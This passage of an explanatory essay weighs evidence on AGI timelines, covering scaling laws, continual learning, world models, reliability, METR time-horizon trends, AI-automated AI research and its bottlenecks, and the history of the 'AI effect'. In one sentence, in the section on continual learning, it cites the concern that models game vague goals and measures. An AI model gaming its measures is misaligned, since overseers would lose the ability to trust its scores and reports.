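L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, A and B are constants, and E is the error that no model can remove. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term (A/N^0.34) is about 0.82 times the data term (B/D^0.28). An infinitely large model would reduce the size term to zero, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. Because D has an exponent of only 0.28, the developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. The gap in efficiency between models and people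 is a factor of 50,000 or more. If the formula holds for much larger models, learning as efficiently as a person will therefore require a different method of learning, which has yet to be discovered.

AGI may not need that efficiency, however. A company pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford inefficient training for any task with plenty of data. Models that learned slowly in training can also adapt quickly afterward. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This counts against the claim that current methods produce only skills that are fixed after training. But the result may not extend to work like therapy, because a puzzle game has few rules and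 shows players their mistakes at once, while a therapist may wait months to learn whether she was right.

### Continual learning

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use information from the current session, and software can save notes for the next one, but the model itself doesn't improve with practice. A model capable of continual learning would retain what it learned from experience, as a new employee does.

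In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but Patel thought that users had no other way to teach a language model.

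Dwarkesh Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast, but he still paid people to do the work. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but it lost its sense of his taste when the session ended. He guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies would have little reason to train skills into models in advance if they were close to building a humanlike learner.

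The problem was still there in September 2026, when Patel hosted three researchers for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said that when developers keep adjusting a model to one company or task with small updates, it starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of updates. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less of it because it changes the parameters very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

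People disagree about whether continual learning requires a discovery. Replying to Patel's 2025 essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the difference between human and machine learning one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could also do. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each one, but both weaknesses are shrinking. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, suggests that developers could imitate continual learning with long sessions and better memory, and that they had hardly tried to. O'Neill and the other guests expect companies to release updated models every week, then every day and finally every hour. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks agents need a different method that never stops learning. In Sequoia Capital's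 *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with ideas the two have developed. They have founded a company to build such agents, so they have a financial interest in the question.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave Patel a different reply in 2025. He argued that AI would first become a superhuman programmer and then speed up research so much that continual learning would soon follow. Patel now accepts similar reasoning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

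He has not concluded that models can now learn on the job. GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor," he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). But he has, in effect, given up the premise that AI must learn like an employee before it can transform the world. An AI that can't learn an editor's job might still discover a way for later systems to learn it.

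Patel changed his mind mainly because of how fast AI improved at mathematics. He thinks AI research is similar, because a researcher can try an idea and get a score. For example, she can test a new training method by measuring how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, without needing a theory of why the method works. Patel also reports that better data explained more of the progress in the first phase of training since 2019 than better network designs did, based on a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. Most of the gain from data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

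Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objected that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel suggested several measures, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. But Astra already outdoes the median person on nearly all levels of one set of unfamiliar games, and Patel says it still can't replace his editor. A more realistic test of learning on the job would have an AI work for one employer for six months, but each experiment would then take that long. Unless someone finds a quicker, reliable measure, automated research could speed up progress in many areas while learning on the job improves more slowly.

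### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. He uses the term "world model" for the machinery that predicts what will happen given the present state of the world and a possible action, such as that a full cup of coffee will spill if someone tilts it. A system with a world model can compare plans before acting. LeCun thinks text contains too little of what children learn by looking and touching. A machine without that knowledge would have trouble planning in unfamiliar surroundings and could not do a plumber's job.

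Learning from video is difficult because nobody can predict every pixel, such as those showing how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, turns a scene into a compact description and predicts the next description, which can omit such details. His group at Meta trained one such system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and released it in 2025. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun has since left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models.

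Robotics supplies the best evidence that present AI systems are missing something. Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours. AI systems have had millions of hours of demonstrations and still can't do complex, open-ended physical work. The arm works well enough when a person controls it, so at least part of the problem must be in the software.

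The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in December 2025 that language models lack world models, which he thinks is one reason they ignore instructions not to make things up, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He has long wanted AI to use symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. Nine months later, testers at ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle games, found that Astra was doing something like this by keeping compact notes on the state of each puzzle and on what each control did.

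In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating" and the model impressive, but he challenged Greg Brockman's suggestion that it was AGI. He wrote that success at the puzzles did not prove that, and that the key question was how robust the new ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, though he called the whole assessment very tentative. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet in 2024 about ten varied tasks, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet done any of them. According to the AGI Society, the two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

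Astra's notes are good evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't form world models at all. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's view that kitchens will require a new kind of system, because a puzzle, unlike a kitchen, has exact rules and only a handful of objects. Even Ege Erdil, who argued for multi-decade timelines in 2025, predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). If he is right, the simpler physical tasks may not require a new discovery.

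### Reliability

A system that is usually right can still be of little use if somebody has to check everything it does. Even a small error rate can also make a long task likely to fail. LeCun has argued that if each step a language model takes has a probability e of going fatally wrong, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a task of 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time.

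*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's ceiling, the best it can do, but not its floor, the level a user can count on every time. A model that can prove a theorem that defeated mathematicians for a century may still be too unreliable for a job that requires reading a thousand labels a day without a mistake.

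Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on this exam, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This fits LeCun's complaint better than a general charge of carelessness. The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so a fair comparison would give people the same repeated tries.

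Astra's results on longer tasks are lower. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI and another of Patel's guests in September, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then seems dull after they have used it for a while. He thinks the cycle may repeat more often than people expect because models still lack judgment.

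The formula is too pessimistic about agents because it assumes that errors are never corrected. A programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and try again. Similarly, a computer can check every line of a proof that a system writes in Lean. Reliability is harder to achieve where no such check exists. Patel's example in 2025 was doing a small business's taxes, which includes finding missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. He gave even odds that AI could do this as well as a competent manager by 2028. Models have kept getting better at finishing long tasks, which suggests that ordinary development is reducing errors or getting better at catching them. Reliability is therefore probably the gap that least needs a new discovery to close, except where the errors come from problems with vision.

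### Original ideas

Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI long before large companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. If AI can't come up with new ideas, it may be unable to make the discoveries that would close the other gaps.

In November 2025, the frozen-skills essay made the stronger claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field. Mathematical results from 2026 have refuted it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, makes the narrower claim that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields.

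O'Neill similarly distinguishes improving a score from deciding what to aim for. His example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a network to predict large amounts of text. O'Neill argues that no amount of optimizing game players would have suggested that, and nobody knows whether AI could make such a leap. Schulman has noticed a smaller sign of the same weakness in models trained with reinforcement learning, which keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories.

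Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's observation. He argues that because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability to ask powerful questions, much important work must not depend on that ability. He thinks AI research depends on it even less than mathematics does. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, but many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central idea. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent system that combines known ideas could have found it too.

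Goertzel's complaint about the lack of original ideas also gives only limited reason to doubt that AGI is near. A machine that did everything an expert can do, only faster, would satisfy most economic definitions of AGI, because few jobs require anyone to found a new field. The lack of original ideas would delay AGI mainly by slowing research on everything else that is missing. O'Neill considers this a likely reason why an intelligence explosion might not have happened by 2036, since further progress might need basic techniques that people haven't found and existing AI can't invent.

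### Whether the gaps will close together

Suppose Ana thinks AGI requires closing all five gaps, and she gives each a 70 percent chance of closing by 2035. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them close by then is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If automated AI research will close either all of them or none, the chance is 70 percent. Ana can therefore more than quadruple her forecast by changing her mind about how the gaps are connected, without changing her estimate for any of them. Patel made this kind of change in November 2026, when he decided that progress in AI research would lead to the other abilities.

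In his debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Besides the laundry-folding robots, Erdil expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store. Yet his median forecast for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are consistent if several gaps close soon and the last ones take another decade.

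## Trends in capability and the bottlenecks that might slow them

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. People who expect AGI within a few years usually start from measured trends, the best known of which is METR's. Doubters reply that this trend is based on the wrong kind of task, or that shortages of chips, data and time for experiments will slow it.

### METR's time horizon

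Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50 percent time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

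p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1, an agent would finish 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

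The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has grown faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models now have a horizon of about a working week. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

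This was faster than some close observers expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too low, because a model released in February had a horizon of about 12 hours.

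Each figure is uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the same model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long they take people. In January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling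 time wrong as well.

Doublings of the AI time horizon may not always be equally large steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons grew through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so their growth in those years probably overstates their progress somewhat. But the horizon has since gone from about five hours to about forty, and Fithian finds that difficulty rises steadily with task length in that range.

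Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but no scale of AI capability has equal units like these, so nobody can say whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This is a good reason not to treat a tenfold longer horizon as a tenfold increase in intelligence, but it matters less for forecasting only the horizon.

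### From a trend to a date

To grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the time horizon has to increase by a factor of 50, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. A doubling time of 110 days (3.6 months) gives a date of August 2028, 131 days gives November 2028, and 196 days gives November 2029. If the true horizon today is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, reaching a working year takes another 1.2 doublings, which add only about four months at the fastest of these rates. An error in the growth rate therefore moves the date more than an error in the starting point.

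She also has to assume that growth continues. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the data can't rule one out, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. METR doesn't fit such a curve because tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

Even a system with a one-year time horizon would not necessarily be AGI. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and few jobs consist entirely of such work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other areas, but with very different horizons, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

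### The mathematics of 2026

The most dramatic progress of 2026 was in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than people resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any year. The Riemann hypothesis was the second Millennium Prize problem that AI resolved in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each.

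OpenAI's October results are useful because they also show how often a model fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372. Of those 372, the model fully solved about 234 (63 percent) and proved special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions amount to 6 percent of the problems it attempted. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

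Only 21 percent of OpenAI's mathematical results are counterexamples. djbinder finds about the same share among AI's solutions to the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade. These figures suggest that AI's success at mathematics doesn't come mainly from searching quickly for counterexamples, which takes less insight than proving a general theorem.

These results are strong evidence that models can do original technical work at the highest level, but weaker evidence about work that no proof checker can verify. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. AI research is an important case because it includes both easily checked and less checkable work.

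### AI research done by AI

The argument for a very early date depends on what researchers call recursive self-improvement. AI does part of the work of improving AI, so better models arrive sooner and then do a larger part of that work. If this loop becomes fast enough, any forecast based on past growth will give too late a date.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, yet OpenAI says that people are still central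 to AI development.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in improving its models had roughly doubled in speed. It based this on eleven weeks at the company, where its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup.

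The figure for models from all developers is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size could easily be half or twice what METR reports.

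When AI does the research that improves AI, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in 12 months, and that each doubling of ability doubles the pace of research. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second will take 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third less than 7. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would take only 48 months in total, so progress would run into some physical limit within four years. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress gradually slows.

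Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Patel's more recent forecast of expert-level AI by 2030 depends on a similar self-improvement loop.

### Chips, experiments, data and power

In his 2025 case for multi-decade timelines, Erdil argued that a shortage of computing power would limit the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Researchers need to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as other AI work. A company with ten times as many researchers but no more chips can't run ten times as many large experiments.

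If a project needs 50 days of coding and analysis and 50 days of waiting for experiments, AI agents that do the first part ten times as fast cut the total from 100 days to 55. Even if they do that part instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so they can at most double its speed unless the experiments also get faster.

The absence of bottlenecks at Anthropic is only weak evidence against this argument. A company that has doubled its speed might not yet notice a bottleneck that limits progress to three times the old rate.

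A better reply from Erdil's opponents is that agents could make experiments more productive by trying ideas on small models first, dropping bad runs early and writing code that gets more out of each chip. OpenAI's agents are already good at watching training runs. They are still poor at the code that serves models, and improving that code is one way to free up chips for research.

Some of the recent growth may also have come from companies devoting a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning, which they cannot do indefinitely. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued early in 2026 that the fast trend would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. A company that spends 1 percent of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and still have 90 percent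 left for other things. Another tenfold increase would use all of it, so reinforcement learning could then grow only as fast as the company's total computing. The post nevertheless said that the pace at the time suggested a median of about three years to AGI. METR's doubling time was still 3.6 months in November 2026, so its tests did not yet show a slowdown.

Total computing power can keep growing, but chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, and faster software research does little to shorten those times. Data is a problem mainly outside mathematics and programming. A model can practice on millions of math or programming problems that a computer checks, but nobody can quickly produce millions of realistic business negotiations with known outcomes.

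Erdil could be right even if none of these limits stops progress. His median forecast for full automation is 2040, which is 14 years away, and full automation includes physical work as well as research.

### Real work and open-ended tasks

Another objection to the trend is that it is based on unusually tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work their employees give to AI. At a success rate of 80 percent, the horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For the same models, estimates based on the trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because the horizon on real work at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

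The comparison has weaknesses. Some tasks that employees assign may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models could be ahead. And the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks did double in seven months. Still, although agents finish nearly half of those tasks, they succeed four times out of five only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Length seems to be a poor guide to which real tasks they will fail. An agent can fail a short task because it doesn't know something that everyone in the office knows.

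How much the gap matters depends on the growth rate. The table shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours from each starting point.

| Doubling time | From 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | From 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | August 2028 | October 2030 |
| 196 days | November 2029 | October 2033 |
| 365 days | July 2032 | October 2039 |

If AI improves as fast at real work as at METR's tasks, its much lower starting point delays the date by only about two years. If its time horizon on real work doubles just once a year, the date is close to Erdil's 2040. Someone can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect a long wait, provided that AI improves several times more slowly at real work.

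*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The likely cause is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable results, and it may take years to learn whether, for example, a research direction was a good choice.

METR's new judgment tasks fit their description, though not perfectly. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America reports that Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, was "borderline above the bar" at designing them, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. So models are also getting better at open-ended work, and the disagreement is about how quickly. There are still too few such tasks to measure a trend.

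Kapoor and Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and remain under human control. The 2026 essay calls AI transformative and predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argues that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital has to settle who is liable for a mistake, retrain its staff and persuade its regulator, however good the model is. This is a strong argument against rapid changes in employment or economic growth, but a weaker one against AGI itself if AGI is defined by capability. The essay treats the automation of AI research as a serious possibility but does not assume that it would lead to superintelligence.

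### Doubts that remain reasonable

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tries to say which doubts a well-informed person can still hold. He addresses three predictions that many people in AI safety share: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, this automation will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon afterward.

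Williams rejects doubts that he thinks no longer fit the evidence, such as dismissing models as fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall, and assuming that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines can't reproduce. He remains skeptical about speed and scale, because he thinks self-improvement could be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. He knows of no decisive argument for these remaining doubts, so he thinks skeptics have to accept that they might be wrong.

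One of his general reasons is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it is extraordinary to predict the largest and fastest transformation in history. This reason is strongest against the third prediction, which has little direct evidence so far. It is less persuasive against the first, since OpenAI and METR have already measured AI doing a substantial amount of AI research.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

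Both sides expect AI to solve more mathematics problems, so further solutions would no longer help show which side is right. Ana would learn more from the time horizon on real work. If OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes doubles every 110 days, it will reach about 2 hours 40 minutes in November 2027. If it doubles once a year, it will be 32 minutes by then. A result near either figure would be strong evidence about whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to real work.

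A second visit by METR to Anthropic would test Erdil's bottleneck, a shortage of chips for experiments. If agents are doing much more of the research by then, progress at four or five times its old rate would mean that the shortage is not yet a serious limit. If progress is still only about twice as fast as it used to be, the shortage probably is one.

Sarma and colleagues propose two other signs that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. At the current rate, METR's horizon will reach three working weeks around May 2027. That would come close to the first sign, though a real project, with changing requirements and a customer who can reject the work, would be stronger evidence. For the second sign, OpenAI's 46 percent covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers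 chose to hand over, so it does not measure how much research is automated.

A simple sign of progress on open-ended work would be METR using evaluations that a model designed because its staff thought they were the best available. Kapoor and his coauthors expect social change to be slower. If, within two or three years, employers reorganize the work that models already do well, institutions slow change less than the three authors think.

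Several of these tests depend on what companies choose to publish. Naam wants Anthropic to release figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic, which has the strongest reported speedup, also has the same gap between benchmark scores and daily work.

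## How tasks stop counting as intelligence once machines do them

People who expect AGI soon and people who doubt it can agree in advance on what a result would show, and still disagree once it comes in. One reason is the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine has done a task, that the task never required much intelligence. If this habit is only a prejudice, doubters can keep denying that AGI has arrived, whatever machines achieve. But sometimes a machine's success shows that the task was a poor test of intelligence, and then people are right to stop using it as one.

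### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the AI effect, that artificial intelligence "is whatever hasn't been done yet," misquotes Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on user interfaces at Xerox's research center. Tesler's *CV* gives his actual words, from about 1970, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to say that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

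The misquoted version is a joke about the name of a research field. Early AI researchers wrote programs that could factor polynomials and do calculus, and succeeded so well that the work became part of the study of algorithms, without anyone having to think less of the programs. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself, and it matters much more for forecasts because AGI can never arrive if intelligence means whatever machines can't do.

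The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the wrong wording in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), although he explained the idea much as Tesler did. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traced the saying through half a century of books and magazines. The earliest source he lists for the wording Tesler preferred is a 2017 book by the chess champion Garry Kasparov, so the evidence for what Tesler said in 1970 is mostly his own memory.

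Others noticed the pattern too. In 1971 Donald Michie credited his fellow researcher Bertram Raphael with saying that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking." By the mid-1980s, "If it works, it isn't AI" was an anonymous joke.

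John McCarthy, who named the field, is usually credited with saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." O'Toole could trace that attribution back no further than October 2011, the month McCarthy died. Three well-known books on AI have since repeated the attribution, all citing a 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi.

Rodney Brooks, then director of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Wired* in 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just computation. In MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), he called the idea that AI had failed a "stupid myth." He said people "just don't notice" the AI systems that were already tuning fuel injection in cars and choosing gates for arriving planes.

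Nearly all these remarks come from AI researchers, who had an interest in getting more credit for their work. They seldom name the critics, and McCorduck names none of those in her "chorus". To find out whether people changed their standards, one has to compare what the same person said before and after a machine succeeded.

### Chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, predicted the AI effect before any computer could play a full game of chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he wrote that people generally thought skillful chess required thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that thinking could be mechanized or narrow their idea of thinking. Shannon himself had discounted an earlier machine, built in 1914 by the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo, that could always checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. He considered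 the task relatively simple because someone can write down explicit rules for good moves in that ending.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Opening Moves*, Shannon saw no practical importance in a chess program but hoped it would be a first step that helped researchers attack other problems. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further in 1958, writing that if someone built a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

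Good evidence against Hofstadter's guess appeared within a few years. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his chess program Belle play one another. Each additional move of lookahead, counting each side's moves separately, added roughly 200 rating points, enough for a version to score about 75% against the one before it. Engineers could apparently make a program better at chess by running it on faster hardware.

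IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. American Heritage reported in 2001 that most people had come to see the win as proof only that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

Hofstadter had changed his mind a year before the match, when an earlier version of Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. Kasparov was still a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter had made Tesler's remark famous, and he became one of the clearest examples of it. But he had good reason to change his mind, because his 1979 claim that only a general intelligence could play championship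 chess was a prediction about how a program would have to work, and Deep Blue proved it false.

McCarthy reacted differently. He is credited with complaining that nobody calls a working program AI, yet Vardi's 2012 article *Artificial Intelligence* describes him as "rather dismissive" of Deep Blue. His objection was to the research. He wanted to use chess as biologists use fruit flies, to learn how something works, and he thought the focus on winning tournaments had hurt the science. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he compared computer chess to a field of genetics that had spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. He could hold that view without changing his idea of intelligence.

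Other critics never accepted the test. When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, John Searle said that it didn't know it had won, consistent with his Chinese Room argument. A critic in The American Scholar makes a similar argument, starting from the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. He concludes that computers will keep producing feats that look like thought but aren't. These two critics haven't changed their standards as machines improved. But their arguments don't imply that machines will fail at any task, and Lovelace's remark fits Deep Blue better than it fits a trained network, whose developers often don't know how to do what it does.

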